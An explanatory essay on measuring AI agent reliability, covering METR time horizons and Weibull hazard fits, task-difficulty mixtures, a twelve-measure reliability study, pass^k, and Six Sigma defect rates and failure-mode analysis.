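| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 9 min |
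| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 21 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 49 min |

The constant hazard rate fits the oldest model well but the newest poorly. For Opus 4.6, even k = 0.6 is too optimistic, and a value near 0.5 would fit better.

METR's 80 percent horizons come from the same fitted curve as its 50 percent horizons, so the two aren't independent measurements. The curve is also sensitive to failures on easy tasks. METR recalculated the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's results, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50 percent sooner. Since a few failures on such short tasks can move the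 50 percent horizon by three hours, it would be unwise to rely on the exact value of k.

### Recovery, or a mixture of tasks

A falling hazard suggests that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, but METR's results can't show this directly because the scoring program records only whether a run passed, not when it went wrong. Hamilton's curve compares short tasks with long ones, and it implies that an unidentified factor makes long tasks easier than their length suggests. With a ten-hour horizon and k = 0.6, an agent has a 55 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task, but only a 25 percent chance of completing eight one-hour tasks in a row.

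Recovery from mistakes could explain why the curve flattens, but only if the agent can go back later and fix mistakes it missed at first, as in Miranda's model of a run that goes off track and returns. If the agent only repaired a fixed share of its mistakes immediately, the hazard would be lower but still constant.

Agents repair many of their errors, but the evidence is patchy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the conference version of METR's original study, attributes longer horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, but its summary gives no repair rate. In the failed runs reported by Qi and colleagues, agents corrected 54 percent of their wrong steps, and the share in successful runs is presumably higher. But Mittal's older models and the one in Serval's ledger test rarely recovered on their own.

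Agents may recover more often when something exposes their mistakes. A programming agent can see its tests fail, but nothing in Serval's ledger showed that a number was wrong. If so, agents should be able to recover fairly well on METR's software tasks. But none of these studies measured whether agents repair a larger share of their errors on long tasks than on short ones, so they don't confirm that recovery changes how success rates fall as tasks get longer.

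The other explanation needs no change in the agent's behaviour at all, and Ord had raised it in his first essay. Some tasks may simply be harder per minute than others. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The hazard on every task is constant. Overall success is then

P(success) = ½ × 2^(−t/1) + ½ × 2^(−t/10)

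with t in hours. This falls to 50 percent at 2.6 hours. At 5.2 hours, constant hazard would predict 25 percent, but the mixture gives 36 percent, almost exactly what the Weibull curve gives with k = 0.6. By then the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, and the remaining successes are nearly all on easy ones. An observer who pooled the tasks would conclude that the hazard had fallen.

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether a model is about equally likely to succeed on all tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If every task at GPT-5's horizon were a coin toss, six independent runs of a task would all have the same outcome only about 3 percent of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's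 runs on a task had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected from independent runs with the success rates from a standard fit.

This is good evidence for a mixture. Human time leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model, and the model tends to meet the same obstacle on every attempt. The evidence doesn't rule out recovery, since an agent could also recover reliably on some tasks and never on others. But "a chance of failure per minute" is a doubtful description of many individual tasks, because a model that fails six times out of six isn't failing by chance. Running such a task again, or taking a vote among several runs, won't help much.

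Nguyen and Fithian also estimated how hard each task was for the models, and found that difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. The apparent hazard is close to zero over that range, probably because METR's half-hour tasks happen not to be much harder than its shorter ones. Difficulty rose more or less steadily with the logarithm of human time below and above that range, so a single value of k does not capture the flat stretch.

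The comparison with people has a similar weakness. Hamilton's value of k was about 0.37 for humans, compared with 0.6 for agents. But the human results combine people of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty, and each kind of mixing lowers k. The difference may still be a sign of some important gap between people and agents, which is how Ord interprets it.

### Why the data stop well short of parts per million

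The example with easy and hard tasks resembles the Weibull curve only in the middle, so the two can be close for tasks of several hours and still differ greatly for very short ones. Its 99 percent horizon is 1/98 of its 50 percent horizon, compared with 1/1,160 for the Weibull. If the 50 percent horizon is scaled up to ten hours, the example allows tasks of about 0.12 seconds at 3.4 failures per million, some 2,400 times longer than the Weibull does.

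METR's suite is too small to measure even a 99 percent horizon. METR estimates that this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than the whole suite contains. It would also require that far fewer than 1 percent of the tasks be broken or unfair. If 2 percent were impossible, no model could score above 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would be measured as zero.

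Measuring failures in parts per million would take far more runs than the roughly one thousand used to evaluate one model. If all thousand succeeded and were independent, they would support an upper bound of about 3,000 failures per million, nearly nine hundred times the six sigma target. The repeated runs show that they aren't independent, so the real bound would be looser.

The measurements of human time aren't precise enough either. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that expert estimates are slightly less accurate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. None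 of these adjustments changes the doubling time much, so the data are a much better measure of how fast models improve than of how long a task a given model can be trusted with.

According to Ord, METR's own curve and the Weibull fit the observed results about equally well, with METR's slightly ahead, but the Weibull's 99 percent horizon is only a twentieth as long. He calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". The gap is wider at six sigma. If both curves pass through Opus 4.6's 50 and 80 percent horizons, METR's gives a six sigma horizon of about 28 millionths of a second of human work, and the Weibull gives about half a millionth. Ord's original formula gives a fifth of a second. All three horizons are shorter than the shortest tasks in the suite, which take about one second, and the first two are shorter than the roughly one thousandth of a second a nerve cell needs to fire.

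METR also tried a version of its curve that caps success at 99.5 percent. It chose the cap after seeing research that suggests people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts. This version predicted held-out results about as well as the standard one. On this curve, a model fails at least 5,000 times per million attempts at tasks of any length, so no task is short enough to meet the six sigma target.

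## A study that scores agents on twelve measures of reliability

In METR's repeated runs, GPT-5 passed some tasks every time and failed others every time. Neither a time horizon nor DPMO can distinguish such a model from one that fails at random. DPMO also gives a lost customer record the same weight as a typing error. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same two criticisms of average success rate, the usual score for agents. It borrows ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures.

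| Dimension | What it covers | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task go the same way | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with changed conditions | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence shows when it will fail | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
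| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Compliance, harm severity |

### How the scores work

Outcome consistency is probably the most informative of the twelve. If p is the share of runs of one task that succeed, then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

On outcome consistency, a task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. The first version of the study used a faulty formula that gave 0 to any task with mixed results. An agent that fails every run gets a perfect score, so outcome consistency should be reported with accuracy. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online scoreboard, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds on 17 percent of tasks and has the fifth-highest outcome consistency.

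Each robustness measure is a ratio, capped at 1:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy

An agent whose accuracy drops from 80 to 72 percent when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.9.

For predictability, the agent rates its confidence after each task. The main score comes from the Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts:

predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

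The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose two agents each complete 70 percent of their tasks. The first reports 70 percent confidence every time and scores 0.79. It is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its success rate, but a manager can't use that confidence to pick out the failures. The second reports 95 percent confidence on its successes and 30 percent on its failures, and scores 0.97. It has good discrimination, so the manager can use its confidence to pick out the failures.

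This score depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. An agent that reports its true average success rate as its confidence on every task scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds nine times in ten.

The safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how bad the results are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

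Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and a task with several violations gets the severity of the worst one. Skipping an identity check is a violation even if the caller turns out to be the real customer.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which came out between early 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 questions from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from a benchmark named τ-bench. (τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but earlier researchers had found mistakes or ambiguities in the other 24.)

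Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so most of the variation came from other causes, such as how a server groups requests. They then had GPT-4o reword each task five times, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also changed date formats and data field names, and simulated faults in a fifth of tool calls. GPT-4o also read the logs to judge rule violations.

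Nearly every model performed well under the simulated faults, but the test may have been too easy. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times before it returns an error, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of success. All three retries fail 10.5 percent of the time, so an error would reach the agent on only about 2 percent of calls. Rewording the instructions distinguished between the models much better.

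The main finding is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in overall reliability, which is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, meaning they became better at estimating how often they would fail. Discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks they had failed, did not improve on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

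The tracker covers models up to spring 2026. Princeton reports that the latest models were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 62.8 percent accuracy and 0.79 reliability on one benchmark, apparently GAIA, and 79.5 percent accuracy and 0.89 reliability on the other.

Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 percent, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. This difference is partly due to how reliability is scored. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and every agent already scores at least 0.84 on it, so that third had little room to rise. The flat results for outcome consistency and for discrimination on GAIA are better evidence that reliability has lagged behind accuracy, because neither was close to its maximum.

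### The chance that every attempt succeeds

τ-bench has its own measure of consistency, which treats repeated failure as failure. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. It contrasts with the older pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Programmers can reasonably use pass@k when tests will identify the good attempt, but an airline can't refund a customer eight times and keep the best refund.

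If an agent attempts each task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54 percent.

Suppose two agents each succeed on 90 percent of attempts. One always fails the same 10 percent of tasks, while the other has a 10 percent chance of failing any task.

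| | Fails the same tenth | Fails a random tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 90% | 90% |
| All 5 attempts succeed | 90% | 59% |
| All 8 attempts succeed | 90% | 43% |
| All 20 attempts succeed | 90% | 12% |
| At least one of 8 succeeds | 90% | practically 100% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.0 | 0.64 |

If each attempt is one opportunity, both agents have 100,000 DPMO. Rabanser and colleagues prefer the first kind of agent, because a company can find the tasks it always fails and give them to people. That is sensible if the tasks recur and someone can recognise them. But the second agent is easier to improve. If the answers can be compared, a majority vote of five attempts would reduce its error rate from 10 percent to about 0.9 percent, but would not reduce the first agent's error rate. If every customer makes a single request, both agents fail the same number of customers.

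Real agents differ in this way too. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, 20 times each:

| Model | Average success | DPMO, one opportunity per attempt | All 20 attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 335,000 | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 417,000 | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 426,000 | 17.6% |

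GPT-6 Astra is close to Kimi-K3 and well behind Claude Opus 5 on DPMO, but on repeated success it nearly matches Opus 5 and is far ahead of Kimi-K3.

Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, tested models eight times on each of a set of auditing tasks. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each succeeded on 29 percent of attempts, but GLM-5.2 succeeded all eight times on 16 percent of the tasks and Kimi K3 on none. The best model succeeded on 69 percent of attempts and got 44 percent of the tasks right all eight times. If it had been equally likely to fail every task, it would have got only about 5 percent of them right all eight times, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks.

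The strongest models can be very consistent in some kinds of work. In the software jobs tested by Wan and colleagues, all 19 models solved between 85 and 92 percent of tasks at least once in five attempts, but the share they solved all five times ranged from 42 to 86 percent. The leading models' all-five scores were only 2 to 4 percentage points below their averages, while the score of the small gpt-5.4-mini was 26 points below. This does not contradict the Princeton finding that small models are often more consistent, because the Princeton measure counts repeated failure as consistency and the all-five score counts only repeated success. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each of 18 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test named after Six Sigma's improvement cycle (define, measure, analyse, improve, control). Its outcome consistency on those tasks would be a perfect 1,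 while its pass^3, which credits only success in all three attempts, is zero.

### Misspelt names and deleted records

Consistency doesn't help with the other complaint about DPMO, that it ignores how much harm a defect does. Suppose two agents each update a million customer records and make 1,000 mistakes, so each has 1,000 DPMO. The first agent only misspells names. The second misspells 990 names and deletes 10 records. If a misspelling costs $2 to correct and a deleted record costs $5,000 to reconstruct and apologise for, then

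expected cost = sum of (number of defects of each kind × cost of one)

First agent: 1,000 × $2 = $2,000

Second agent: 990 × $2 + 10 × $5,000 = $51,980

The second agent costs 26 times as much. With the same mix of mistakes, it would have to reach about 38 DPMO to match the first agent's cost at 1,000. These costs are invented, but the first agent would be cheaper with any realistic ones.

Rabanser and colleagues give a similar example of two file-management agents with the same accuracy, one of which misnames folders while the other permanently deletes documents. Yet their safety score is nearly the same for the two agents that update customer records. If each record is a separate task and the judge rates misspellings at the lowest severity and deletions at the highest, the first agent scores 0.99975 and the second 0.99974. The score counts a deletion as only four times as bad as a misspelling,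 although a deletion costs 2,500 times as much in the customer-records example.

The study leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare catastrophes. That is a good reason, but the safety score is also an average and hides them too. For τ-bench, the study also reports the number of violations at each level of severity, which is more useful.

### Six Sigma's reply

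A Six Sigma practitioner would object that no competent team treats a misspelling and a deletion as equally serious. The team first asks customers what matters to them and turns the answers into the "critical to quality" requirements counted under the ISO standard. These would include keeping every record but might not include spelling a name exactly right.

The team can then rank the possible failures by a method called failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers were using decades before Six Sigma. For each way the process could fail, they give a score from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood, and for how hard the failure is to detect before it does damage. Multiplying the three gives a risk priority number:

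risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

A team might score the second agent's mistakes like this:

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt name | 2 | 6 | 9 | 108 |
| Deleted record | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |

The two failures tie, even though the deletions cost about 25 times as much in total. The scores are only rankings, so a severity of 9 doesn't mean 4.5 times the harm of a severity of 2, and multiplying scores can give silly results. Carmakers recognised this problem, and their 2019 handbook replaced the multiplied score with a table that gives priority to severity.

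Detection is still worth considering, because the expected-cost calculation left it out. If a nightly check catches nine of the ten deletions in time to restore the records from a backup at $100 each, the second agent's mistakes cost $7,880 instead of $51,980, but its DPMO remains 1,000.

So the reply defends Six Sigma well as a way of working, but it does little to defend DPMO as a measure of an agent, because the DPMO calculation leaves out the severity scores. Someone who reads that an agent makes 3.4 defects per million opportunities can't tell how carefully, if at all, its makers ranked the failures.

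The ranking also requires a team to list the failures beforehand. A team can do that for a machine that drills holes, and perhaps for an agent that only updates records. It is much harder for an agent with web access and many tools because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, nobody can list everything such an agent may encounter.

A better way to combine severity with a defect rate is to set a separate limit for each class of failure, as aviation does. Regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours and tolerate minor failures far more often. A company could allow its agent 1,000 misspellings per million records and one deletion per ten million. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the agent met the deletion limit would take about 30 million records without a deletion, whereas the Princeton study had 130 ordinary airline runs per model. Denying the agent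 permission to delete records would be much easier than running such a test.
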